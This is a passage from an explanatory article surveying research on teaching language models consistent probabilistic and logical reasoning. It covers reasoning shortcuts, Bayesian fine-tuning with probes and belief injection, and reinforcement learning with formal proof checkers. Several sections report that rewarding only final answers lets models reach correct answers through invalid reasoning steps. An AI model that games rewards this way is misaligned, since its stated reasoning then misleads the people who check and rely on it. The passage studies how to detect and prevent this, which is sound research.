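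To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. At depth 6, the original model scored 95.5% on ordinary rules-first puzzles and 88.3% on the balanced ones, so it had relied on the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on the truth-first puzzles, up from 57.3%. It scored 94.4% on new balanced puzzles, so most of the gap between rules-first and truth-first puzzles remained. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to other cues, such as the average number of premises per rule. That is plausible, but they trained a model with only one cue removed.

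Removing cues requires generating many more puzzles. Balancing the number of rules took ten times as many, and balancing even one combination of three cues would take at least 55 times as many.

BERT may have learned to reason through short chains and relied on cues for long ones, since the model trained on rules-first puzzles scored at least 99.3% on truth-first puzzles up to depth 2. The study also tested an earlier generation of models, which answer without writing anything first. Later reasoning models did much better on hard rules in the studies with Prolog, but those studies tested models that were already trained and didn't check whether a small model trained on one generator's puzzles can solve another's.

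The question matters for PCT because Nafar and colleagues' tests on RuleTaker-pro all use puzzles from one program, which may add its own cue. Each time an answer falls on the wrong side of 0.50, the program moves the average of the text's rule probabilities five points in the desired direction and redraws them. Texts with high answers should therefore contain somewhat more adverbs like "usually", even in rules unrelated to the question. Five points is small compared with the spread of the draws, so the cue is probably weak unless many attempts fail. The penalty should also make such cues less useful, because the mix of adverbs in a text is the same for "Dave is green" and "Dave is round" and can't by itself produce two answers with a ratio of 0.80.

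### More constraints, and ways to check them

The easiest way to pin down the free number t is to add a constraint for each stated fact, such as |P(big) − 1| = 0. The dataset's metadata already lists these facts, and in simple puzzles these constraints leave only one set of answers with no violation. Some other additions aren't enough. For example, requiring the answers for "Dave is green" and "Dave is not green" to add up to 1 stops a model from answering 0 to everything, but the model can still answer 0.45 and 0.55, so t stays free.

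In two-part systems, a designer can edit the rules or train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. For the car, Marconato and colleagues (2026) suggest adding the rule that red and green lights are never on together. The rules of addition can't be changed, but a designer can add labels besides the sum. Counting the readings that fit the two examples with digits shows how much each extra label helps.

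| Labels for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

A network that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 gets the same sum and product as one that reads the digits correctly, and so does a network that swaps 2 and 3. Marconato and colleagues nevertheless claim that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading. Even specialists can overlook a shortcut in a task with four digits, which is a good reason to check constraints with a program.

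Two programs can assess a task's shortcuts before any training. One, *countrss*, estimates how many there are by turning the task into a logical formula and counting the solutions with an approximate solver. The method assumes that the network reads each object separately. The number of possible readings grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts.

The other comes from Takemura and colleagues (2026), who check whether the constraints allow exactly one reading. They use answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for every solution to a set of rules. They also found that in any task without shortcuts, swapping two concept values never turns one valid reading into another. The task with sums and products lacks this property, because swapping 4 and 5 turns one valid reading into another. A task can have this property and still allow shortcuts, so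 the solver has to check for other solutions.

Neither program applies directly to PCT, whose answers can take any value between 0 and 1. For simple puzzles, a designer can instead check whether every starting fact has a label or a constraint that fixes its value.

### Reporting uncertainty about the steps

Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least report which concepts are unreliable. If a network is given a 1 and a 0, and the only label is that the two digits differ, it can't determine which is which. It should therefore give a probability of 0.5 to "1 then 0" and 0.5 to "0 then 1". A network that predicts the digits independently can't represent this, because it would also give a probability of 0.25 to "1 then 1", which contradicts the label. The semantic loss has the same independence problem.

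Marconato and colleagues (2026) describe two methods that help a model report uncertainty about concepts the labels don't determine. The first, *bears*, trains five to ten concept extractors, rewards them for finding different solutions and averages their predictions. The extractors agree on concepts that the labels determine and disagree on the others. The second, *NeSyDM*, trains a single model that fills in the concepts gradually, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. It matched or improved on *bears* in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data. Neither method removes shortcuts, but people can use the reported uncertainty to decide which concepts to label. In experiments with *bears*, this took fewer labels than standard ways of choosing them.

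A PCT model has no obvious way to report such doubt, because its one output already expresses the uncertainty of the rules. An answer of 0.45 for "Dave is green" could mean that the rules imply that probability, or that the model has settled on t = 0.5. Training several PCT models would help to distinguish these cases. If one answers 0.90, another answers 0.45 and both satisfy the constraints, the training hasn't fixed t. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it has, because the models may share a bias, such as the tendency towards low answers that Nafar and colleagues found.

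### Labels on the steps

The most direct remedy is to label the intermediate facts, or concepts. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues (2026), these labels prevented all shortcuts in digit addition and in two sets of artificial image puzzles, but not in the driving task. The main drawback is the amount of labelling required. A sufficiently flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of concepts and get the others wrong, so in the worst case people must label every combination. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, there are about a million. Another method needs fewer labels because people label only a few typical examples of each concept, and new inputs are compared with those. It also prevented all shortcuts except in the driving task, but it works only if the network represents examples of the same concept similarly. Large pretrained models can also supply labels, though they make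 mistakes even on basic visual concepts.

Such labels are easy to produce for RuleTaker-pro, because ProbLog computes the probability of every statement. About 70% of the training questions for the model trained to depth 5 have depths from 1 to 4, and these questions are about the same kinds of statements that serve as intermediate facts in deeper puzzles. The models with and without PCT both learn from these labels, so comparing them measures what the penalty adds when the steps are already labelled. It doesn't show how well PCT would work on texts where only the final answers have labels.

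Even complete concept labels may not be enough when a model has to learn the rules as well as the concepts. Marconato and colleagues call the resulting failures *joint reasoning shortcuts*. In one example, a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can score even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second score from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, the correct answers for the three kinds of training pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1. The model has read each digit's parity correctly but learned the wrong rule for combining the scores, so parity labels would not have exposed the mistake.

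## Training on a probabilistic model's answers, and what this leaves inside the network

PCT and the semantic loss both penalise inconsistent answers. Researchers can also use probability theory in training without a penalty, by having a program compute the correct answers and training the model on them. Nafar and colleagues do this with ProbLog's answers for RuleTaker-pro, both with and without PCT. Two other methods use only such answers, and researchers have looked inside some of the resulting models for the steps that produce the answers.

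### Learning from an assistant that is often wrong

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then receives a simulated user's actual choice. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user never states any preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices. For each feature, the user may prefer high or low values, either strongly or weakly, or have no preference. These five options for each of four features give 625 combinations. Excluding the user with no preferences at all leaves 624, the number of users in the study.

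With only 624 possible users, a program can find the best recommendation exactly. It starts by treating them all as equally likely. After each choice the user makes, it applies *Bayes' rule*, multiplying the probability of each possible user by the probability that this user would have made that choice, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives the program's *belief*, a probability distribution over the user's preferences.

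Suppose three flights differ only in price and the user picks the cheapest. A user who likes low prices would always do that, one who likes high prices never would, and one who doesn't care about price would do it a third of the time.

| Preference | Probability before | Chance of picking the cheapest | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (strongly prefers low prices) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.43 |
| −0.5 (weakly prefers low prices) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.43 |
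| 0 (doesn't care) | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 (weakly prefers high prices) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (strongly prefers high prices) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The average preference is now −0.64. The program scores a flight by multiplying its value for each feature by the average preference for that feature, then adding up the results. This total is the flight's *expected utility*. On a price scale from 0 to 1, a flight at 0.1 scores −0.06 and a flight at 0.9 scores −0.58, so the program recommends the cheaper one.

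The belief about price plays the same role as "Dave is green" in the puzzles, and the answer is only a flight number.

Qiu and colleagues call this program the Bayesian Assistant. After five rounds it picks the user's favourite flight 81% of the time, the best any system could do with so little evidence. Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, picked it 37% of the time after both one round and five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Asking the models to write out a chain of thought did not meaningfully improve their results.

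Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma separately on two sets of example conversations. The recommendations were always the user's favourites in one set and the Bayesian Assistant's guesses in the other. Many of those guesses were wrong, especially in the early rounds. After five rounds, the model trained on the user's favourites reached 61%, and the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses reached 76%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also did better after training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, by 13 and 15 points.

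The Bayesian Assistant's guesses make better training data than the correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain and to update. In an early round, the user's favourite often depends on preferences that the conversation hasn't revealed yet, so the model can't fully predict the correct answer from what it has seen. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on the evidence in the conversation, so a model can learn from every example how the guess follows from the evidence.

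The skill carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, Gemma scored 66% after training on the Bayesian program's answers, 53% after training on the correct answers and 37% with neither kind of training. On a web-shopping task with real products, for which there is no Bayesian program to imitate, the scores were 73%, 61% and 54% in the same order.

### Training on whole distributions

Most everyday questions don't come with a list of possible answers. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes *program-based posterior training*, in which a language model invents a scenario with questions and also writes the probability model for it, as a probabilistic program. Running the program gives a distribution over answers to each question, and a smaller language model trains on that distribution.

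In one scenario, teams of five watchmakers compete to assemble watches, and Felix loses three times, with four different teammates each time. The program's average estimate of his dexterity rank among 100 random watchmakers is 34. The losses don't lower the estimate further because each result also depends on his teammates and on conditions such as lighting and tired eyes.

The model answers with an integer from 0 to 100. Let pₖ be the probability that the program gives to integer k, and p̂ₖ the probability that the model gives to it. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

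Loss = −Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ

Suppose that the program gives 0.7 to "30" and 0.3 to "40". A model with the same two probabilities gets a loss of 0.61, while a model that gives 0.99 to "30" and 0.01 to "40" gets 1.39. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the program's, whereas the semantic loss would reward the model for becoming certain of the more likely outcome.

The dataset has 14,912 scenarios and 59,633 questions about sports, healthcare and other subjects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on it and tested them on scenarios with new patterns of wins and losses. Training brought the models' average answers much closer to the programs' answers, and also closer to human judgements of the sports scenarios. For Llama, the R² with human judgements (the proportion of variation that two sets of answers share) rose from 0.51 to 0.78, compared with 0.77 for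 programs from an earlier system.

Calibration also improved on unrelated tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.11, while its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only the mean of each distribution, the gap fell only to 0.22. So the model learned an important part of its calibration from the spread of the program's answers.

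One result suggests a limit to this training. On Qiu and colleagues' recommendation task, it raised Llama's accuracy only from 37.8% to 39.3%. Llama's average cross-entropy fell from 2.91 to 1.25, which is still worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving each of the three flights equal probability. The model had become less overconfident but had hardly learned to infer what the user wanted.

Errors in the programs can also make the labels wrong. In one scenario, pickleball coaches discuss a tournament, and the program gives a probability of 0 that Jin and Carlos narrowly beat Sarah and Maya, although nothing in the discussion rules out such a win. Zhang and colleagues checked some programs against published ones and against human answers, and they call for stronger checks.

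In both methods' main experiments, the model trains on answers and not on the steps that lead to them. Zhang and colleagues leave intermediate steps to future work. Qiu and colleagues asked their models, after training, questions such as how much the user cares about price on a scale from 1 to 5, and the Bayes-trained models answered most accurately. But a model can answer that question well without having used the same information to choose a flight. Qiu and colleagues recommend probes and causal interventions as the next step.

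### Four requirements for a Bayesian model

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) took that step in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. Two of them had also worked on Bayesian teaching. They compared the original Gemma 2 9B, the Bayes-trained version and the answer-trained version. The two trained versions shared a starting point, task and training procedure, so the differences between them should come from the recommendations in their training data.

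They require a model to act as Bayes' rule recommends, represent the right beliefs internally, use those beliefs, and turn them into choices correctly.

| Requirement | Measure | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts Bayesian | Share of recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.33 for guessing |
| Represents the beliefs | Error of the beliefs a probe decodes (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.62 to 0.77 for a uniform guess |
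| Uses the beliefs | Response to injected beliefs | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.50 for never changing the answer |
| Turns beliefs into choices | Accuracy of an explicit calculator that uses the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 and 0.69 for the models themselves |

The accuracy of 0.84 measures how often the model's fifth-round recommendation matches the Bayesian Assistant's, which is sometimes wrong about the user. Qiu and colleagues' 76% is a different measure.

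Tsvilodub and colleagues also checked whether the models' behaviour had other properties that Bayes' rule requires. The rule multiplies together the evidence from each round, so the order of the rounds shouldn't matter. Shuffling the first four made no significant difference to either trained model. When three of the user's choices were random, both models matched the Bayesian Assistant less often, as expected with such poor evidence.

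The trained models differed more in their errors. When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. For the answer-trained model, the figures were 48% and 26%. The Bayes-trained model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Bayesian Assistant's (0.61 against 0.30). Both models were overconfident. On average, they gave probabilities of 74% and 72% to the flight they recommended, while the Bayesian Assistant gave 46% to its own choice.

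### Decoding the beliefs

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs by training probes on the activations in each of Gemma's layers. For each feature, a probe had to predict the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for the five levels of preference. The probes were *linear*, so they could do little more than take weighted sums of the activations. A more complex probe might work out the user's preferences itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

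The error in the table is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the Bayesian Assistant gives level v a probability of P(v) and the probe gives it Q(v), the error is

Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The error is zero when the probe's output matches the correct belief exactly. In the earlier example about price, the correct belief was 0.43, 0.43, 0.14, 0 and 0. An uninformative probe that gave 0.20 for every level would have an error of about 0.61.

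Until about layer 15, the probes did no better than a uniform guess. Their error then fell sharply in both trained models and stayed low up to the last layer. The lowest errors were 0.25 and 0.40 for the beliefs after four rounds, which the model needs for its fifth recommendation, and 0.35 and 0.45 for the beliefs after the fifth round.

On the original Gemma, the same kind of probe stayed close to a uniform guess in every layer. This is good evidence that fine-tuning produced the beliefs and that the probes weren't simply deriving them from the text. The probes' errors may overstate how far the networks' beliefs are from the correct ones, because the networks may contain information that a linear probe can't extract.

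None of this shows that the beliefs affect the recommendations. In conversations where the probe decoded a more accurate belief, the model's choice probabilities were no closer to the Bayesian Assistant's. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that the beliefs may still matter, since a model with the right belief can be unsure when two flights are about equally good. They had to change the beliefs to settle the question.

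### Injecting a different belief

Suppose that a researcher wants to make the model treat the user as someone who strongly prefers long flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They found the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant's belief in that preference was strongest, and averaged the model's activations over them.
2. In a new conversation, they replaced the model's activations with a half-and-half mixture of its own and this average. They did so over eight layers, at the word that reports the user's fourth choice and the 32 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) after it.
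3. They made the same change to the Bayesian Assistant's belief and recorded which flight it then recommended.
4. They checked whether the model's recommendation changed in the same way.

The Bayesian Assistant's recommendation changed in about a third of the conversations, so a model that always or never changed its answer would be right in some conversations by luck. The score therefore averages how often the model switches to the right flight when it should switch and how often it keeps its answer when it should keep it. A model that ignores the injected belief gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5.

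The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and at least 0.75 for every feature and direction. When it failed, it usually kept its old answer rather than switching to a wrong flight. When Tsvilodub and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size, the model's answers hardly changed, so the effect came from the content of the belief and not from the disturbance.

The answer-trained model scored 0.52 according to the paper's text and 0.54 according to its detailed results. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not use the beliefs it encodes. That may be too strong, because they chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model, and the answer-trained model may use its beliefs elsewhere. Its score also rose to 0.61 when they injected beliefs from the Bayes-trained model, so its recommendations depend to some degree on such information. Injecting the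 answer-trained model's beliefs into the Bayes-trained model lowered that model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The two models therefore seem to differ in both the quality of their beliefs and how much they use them.

Sun and colleagues found a related gap when they rewarded Qwen3-8B only for good decisions. Its decisions improved much more than the probabilities it reported.

The intervention had to be large to work. Changing one layer at one position had no effect on the recommendations. In a trial with one feature, changing 32 tokens produced 82% of the switches that should have happened, while changing four produced 24%. The belief seems to be spread over many positions and layers. A researcher who changed only one place where a network seemed to store "Dave is green" might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that belief.

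### A readable belief may be an unused one

Injecting a belief into the Bayes-trained model affected its recommendation most in layers 15 to 22, roughly where probes could first decode the belief. Probes decoded it just as well in the upper layers, but changing it there had no effect on the recommendation.

The likely reason is how information moves through the network. Each layer adds its results to the activations it receives, so a belief that one layer writes tends to remain in later ones. To affect the recommendation, the belief must be copied from the text about the user's choices to the position where the model gives its answer. After the middle layers copy it there, the original is still readable but no longer affects the recommendation. Someone who probed only the upper layers would have found an accurate belief and might have presented it as the reason for the recommendation.

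Qwen 2.5 7B as a whole shows the same gap between the information probes can read and the information the model uses. After Bayesian teaching, it matched the Bayesian Assistant more often than its answer-trained counterpart did, and probes could decode its beliefs. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues injected beliefs, its response was near chance. Injection did affect Llama 3.1 8B and, most strongly, Gemma, although the same training method had left all three models with similar behaviour. The intervention may not have suited Qwen, or Qwen may reach its recommendations by another route.

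### From beliefs to choices

A model can have accurate beliefs and still make poor recommendations. To test the beliefs separately from the recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues put the beliefs decoded by the probes into the Bayesian Assistant's formula, which computes the average preferences and picks the flight with the highest expected utility. If the formula picks much better flights than the model does, the network contains useful information that its recommendations don't reflect.

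| Model | Calculator with Bayes-trained beliefs | Gain over the model itself | Calculator with answer-trained beliefs | Gain over the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

For Gemma and Llama, the calculator adds little to the Bayes-trained model and much more to the answer-trained one. From the Gemma results, Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that a Bayes-trained model's remaining errors come from imperfect beliefs, not from how it uses them. The Qwen results don't fit this conclusion, because the Bayes-trained version loses slightly more than the answer-trained one.

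Even for Gemma, the conclusion depends on the probes. If a better probe could extract more accurate beliefs, the calculator would score higher than 0.86, and the model would be leaving more information unused than it seems to. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the network computes expected utility. The calculator and the Bayes-trained model still gave the three flights different probabilities, though the difference was much smaller than in the answer-trained case. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the step from belief to choice from outside the model, and they acknowledge that how the network carries it out remains open.

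### One update at a time, or all at once

A person who learns from five choices might revise her opinion after each one. Bayes' rule also permits a different route, which waits until the end and combines all the evidence in one calculation:

belief after n rounds ∝ starting belief × P(choice 1) × … × P(choice n)

Here P(choice 1) is the probability that a given user would make the first choice, and "∝" means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1. Both routes give the same belief, so we can't tell from the model's recommendations which one it uses.

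Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to find out by blocking some of the network's links. A network's attention mechanism lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions, and an *attention mask* switches off chosen links between them. One mask, suited to the step-by-step route, let each recommendation draw on the feedback from the round just before, so anything the network had learned earlier had to reach the recommendation through that feedback. The other, suited to the all-at-once route, blocked the links needed to update in intermediate rounds but let the fifth recommendation draw on all the earlier flights and choices.

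The Bayes-trained Gemma's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.68 under the all-at-once mask and to 0.56 under the step-by-step mask. When Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked the same number of tokens at random, accuracy dropped to between 0.28 and 0.38, about chance level. They conclude that the model tends to combine the evidence all at once more than step by step.

The evidence for this is weak. Both masks reduced performance a lot, so neither describes how the network normally works. Some of that loss may have occurred because the model had never trained with blocked connections. The step-by-step mask also assumes that the network stores its running belief at the feedback words, so a network that updated after every round but stored the result elsewhere would fail this test too. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between the masks was smaller.

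In the injection experiment, a belief that the researchers inserted after the fourth choice changed the fifth recommendation, so the network must hold some of its conclusions before the last set of flights appears. It may do part of the computation before that point and part after.

This matters for the claim that training can force a model to follow coherent steps. The Bayes-trained model's answers fit a sequence of five updates, but the model may never perform those updates in order. Likewise, a network could get from "Dave is big" to 0.72 by combining "usually" and "normally" directly, without first computing how likely Dave is to be green.

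### What this means for models trained on rules

The Gemma results show that a network can acquire a usable intermediate quantity even if its training data contains only final answers. So a PCT model may compute intermediate steps even though it prints none. But the models without PCT also learned from ProbLog's answers and may have acquired the same steps. Finding "Dave is green" at 0.90 inside a PCT model would support Nafar and colleagues' claim only if the same model trained without the penalty had a less accurate value or used it less.

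The study can't show that PCT models have such steps, because none of the models it examined was trained with PCT. It is also a preprint, and it covers only one highly structured task and models with seven to nine billion parameters. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave open whether the findings hold for less structured tasks.

The way the two models process text is also a reason to expect a difference. Gemma reads from left to right, so its activations at the user's fourth choice can't depend on flights that appear later. All it can usefully carry forward at that point is information about the user. RoBERTa, the base model for PCT, processes the facts, the rules and the question together, and every position can draw on every other. This arrangement doesn't require it to represent Dave's greenness before computing the probability that he is round.

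The same tests would work on a PCT model, but they need a longer chain of rules than Dave's puzzle has. In that puzzle, the probability that Dave is green is 0.90, which is also the value of the word "usually", so a probe that returned 0.90 might have detected only the word. Suppose the text adds a rule that round people are often cold (0.65), so Dave is cold with probability 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.468. While the network processes "Dave is cold", a researcher can look for 0.72, the probability that Dave is round, which is not the value of any adverb. She should also run the same probe on RoBERTa before fine-tuning, because a weighted sum of two adverbs' values can come close to their product.

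She could then inject activations from texts in which Dave is round with probability 0.12. If the network uses that step, its answer for "cold" should fall from 0.468 to 0.12 × 0.65 = 0.078.

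## Training a model to write steps that can be checked

A PCT model returns only a number, but a model that generates text can write out its steps, which a program can then check.

Researchers first taught models to write checkable steps by having them imitate existing proofs. ProofWriter (2021), a collection of puzzles much like RuleTaker's, includes proofs, so a model can learn to write a proof along with its answer. But imitation requires a reference proof for every training puzzle, and it teaches the model to favour that proof over others that may be just as valid.

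*Reinforcement learning* does not need reference proofs. The model writes several attempts at each puzzle, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program scores only the final answer, training can also reward bad steps that happen to reach the right answer. Several systems published in 2026 therefore add a formal checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the ones before it.

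### What the model writes and what the checker receives

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, using a method called PRoSFI. The paper's logic puzzles use hard rules and come from ProverQA, a synthetic dataset. In one puzzle, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, Hattie has moral courage, and if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. The model must decide whether the statement "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false. It receives each premise as both an English sentence and a logical formula.

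The model first reasons freely in English. It then writes a structured list in which every entry gives an identifier, the premises used, a conclusion in logical notation and the name of a rule of inference. In plain words, the list for Hattie is:

| Identifier | Premises used | Conclusion | Rule named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Hattie has moral courage; everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles | Hattie stands up for her principles | Apply a general rule to one person, then modus ponens |
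| Answer "false" | Step 1; if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains respect | It is false that Hattie does not gain respect | Modus ponens |

(*Modus ponens* is the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".)

A program uses an automatic prover, such as Lean, Z3 or Prover9, to check each entry separately for whether the listed premises imply the conclusion. To keep the steps small, each must use fewer than five premises.

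The model writes only statements, and the prover must find the argument that connects them. This matters because small models are bad at writing formal proofs. When Chen and colleagues had the same model write complete proofs in Lean's own language, only 13.8% of its outputs on hard puzzles earned the full reward. The proofs that Lean accepted were often a single generic command that had little connection to the model's English reasoning.

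### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

PRoSFI gives each response one of four rewards:

- 1.0 if the answer is correct and the checker accepts every step
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but at least one step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right
- 0 if the format is wrong

The model writes eight responses to each puzzle, and the training method compares each response's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose two responses with a correct answer and valid steps earn 1.0, four with a correct answer and a faulty step earn 0.3, and the other two earn 0.1. The average is 0.425, so training makes the four responses with a faulty step less likely. If the reward depended only on the answer, these four would get the same credit as the two with valid steps.

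Chen and colleagues trained the model on 769 puzzles, leaving out those whose answer was "uncertain". They tested it on 64 hard ProverQA puzzles and on 128 even harder ones that they generated, with 16 responses per puzzle. They call a response *sound* if its answer is correct and its reasoning is valid throughout.

| Training | Hard: correct (%) | Hard: sound (%) | Harder: correct (%) | Harder: sound (%) |
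|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 9.0 | – | – |
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Reward for complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Rewarding the answer alone doubled accuracy on the hard puzzles but left most of the reasoning invalid. PRoSFI reached about the same accuracy with more than three times as many sound responses. Chen and colleagues write that training on complete Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with rewarding the answer alone, but their figures show this only for the harder set.

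The errors in the answer-only model's reasoning are easy to overlook because they sound sensible. In one puzzle, it concluded that a character named Miracle was "selfless" because she was not self-centered, although no premise connects the two. In another, it assumed that someone who faced adversity and kept going had overcome the challenge. A prover would not accept either conclusion.

Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced the soundness scores by checking each response for mistakes. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand. It was right about all ten responses from the answer-only model and slightly too strict with the PRoSFI responses, where it marked an unnecessary premise and a misnamed rule as mistakes. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the scoring favoured PRoSFI.

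A separate judge was necessary because the prover checks only the structured list. The preceding free reasoning can contain errors that don't appear in the list, so a response can receive the full reward without being sound.

PRoSFI also worked on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. With eight islanders, one more than in any training puzzle, 80.9% of responses were sound, compared with 47.9% for answer-only training. Accuracy was high with both methods (97.4% and 94.3%).

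### Scoring one step at a time

PRoSFI gives one reward to the whole response, so nine good steps get no credit if a tenth is bad. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes PROOF-R1, which scores each step separately.

Their checker, Z3, tests a step by searching for a counterexample, which is a situation where the premises that the step cites are true but its conclusion is false. A counterexample to Hattie's first step would be a situation where everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, Hattie has moral courage, and Hattie does not stand up for hers. None exists, so the step is valid.

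Accepted conclusions go into a store that later steps can cite. A step that cites a rejected conclusion also fails, even if it would follow from that conclusion. Z3 also helps check whether a step correctly applies the rule it names, and another test rejects steps that only repeat something already stated. A step scores 0 if it is badly formed, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step fails another test, and 1 if it passes them all.

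Credit for the final answer goes only to steps that the answer depends on. The program finds these steps by tracing the cited premises backwards from the last step. Other valid steps get none of this credit, which reduces the incentive to pad proofs with true but irrelevant statements.

The table shows results before and after training. All three models were trained on ProverQA puzzles, so the last two rows show how Qwen3-8B performs on datasets it wasn't trained on.

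| Model and test puzzles | Correct answers (%) | Steps whose conclusion follows (%) | Steps that also apply the named rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProverQA | 46.3 → 54.0 | 50.1 → 54.7 | 9.2 → 23.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8 → 89.3 | 82.6 → 95.0 | 52.5 → 87.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9 → 94.9 | 77.1 → 97.6 | 51.8 → 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO (puzzles written by people) | 88.9 → 90.9 | 64.5 → 82.6 | 38.9 → 59.7 |

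On FOLIO, answer accuracy rose by two points, while the share of valid steps rose by 18 points. The weaker models gained less. For Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, the share of steps whose conclusion follows from the premises rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%. The share that also apply the named rule rose from 18.9% to 41.2%, so this model mostly learned to put its valid steps into the required form.

These figures are for individual steps, but a proof is valid only if every step is valid. If each step has a 70% chance of being valid and the errors are independent, only about 17% of five-step proofs will be valid.

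Zhang and colleagues replaced Z3 with three other checkers, and the pass rates stayed exactly the same. They also had GPT-5.5 judge 2,000 steps without seeing the verdicts, and it agreed with Z3 on over 99% of them.

The accuracy scores in the PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 papers can't be compared directly, even though both used Qwen2.5-7B. The original PRoSFI paper reported solving 93% of ProverQA's hard puzzles, but Zhang and colleagues' own version of PRoSFI solved about 39%, and PROOF-R1 solved 44.9%. They had to rebuild PRoSFI from its description because its code was not public. They also trained with batches of eight instead of 64 and changed only a small set of added weights. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

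Zhang and colleagues prove that if the checker accepts every step behind an answer, the premises imply that answer. The proof assumes that the logical formulas mean the same as the English text and that the premises don't contradict one another. If they do, no situation makes them all true, so Z3 finds no counterexample to any conclusion and accepts every one.

### Other ways to use a checker

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model argue three cases for each puzzle: that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the text doesn't settle it. Lean checks the proofs in the first two, and each argument gets its own reward. Training with these separate rewards brought Qwen3-8B to an average accuracy of 93.7% over six benchmarks. When the researchers swapped the rewards for "true" and "false", accuracy fell to 72.8%, so matching each reward to its own argument matters.

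The same experiments show that a rise in accuracy can be weak evidence about the reward. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 80.7% on the English puzzles and 90.0% when it also received them in Lean's notation. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the second score to 92.7%, while training with random rewards raised it to 91.9%.

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each reasoning step in English and then in a formal version, which a program runs to check the step. The model reads the result before continuing, so it can correct a mistake instead of building on it. The reinforcement learning stage rewards the format and the final answer, but not the validity of each step.

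Cao and colleagues also measured how often ordinary reasoning goes wrong. Their formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains of thought that ended in a correct answer, and 52.4% in those that ended in a wrong one. Some of these steps may have been valid in English and failed because they were badly translated into formal language. Even so, the gap is small, so a correct answer is only a weak sign that the steps behind it are valid.

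### A checkable step with probabilities

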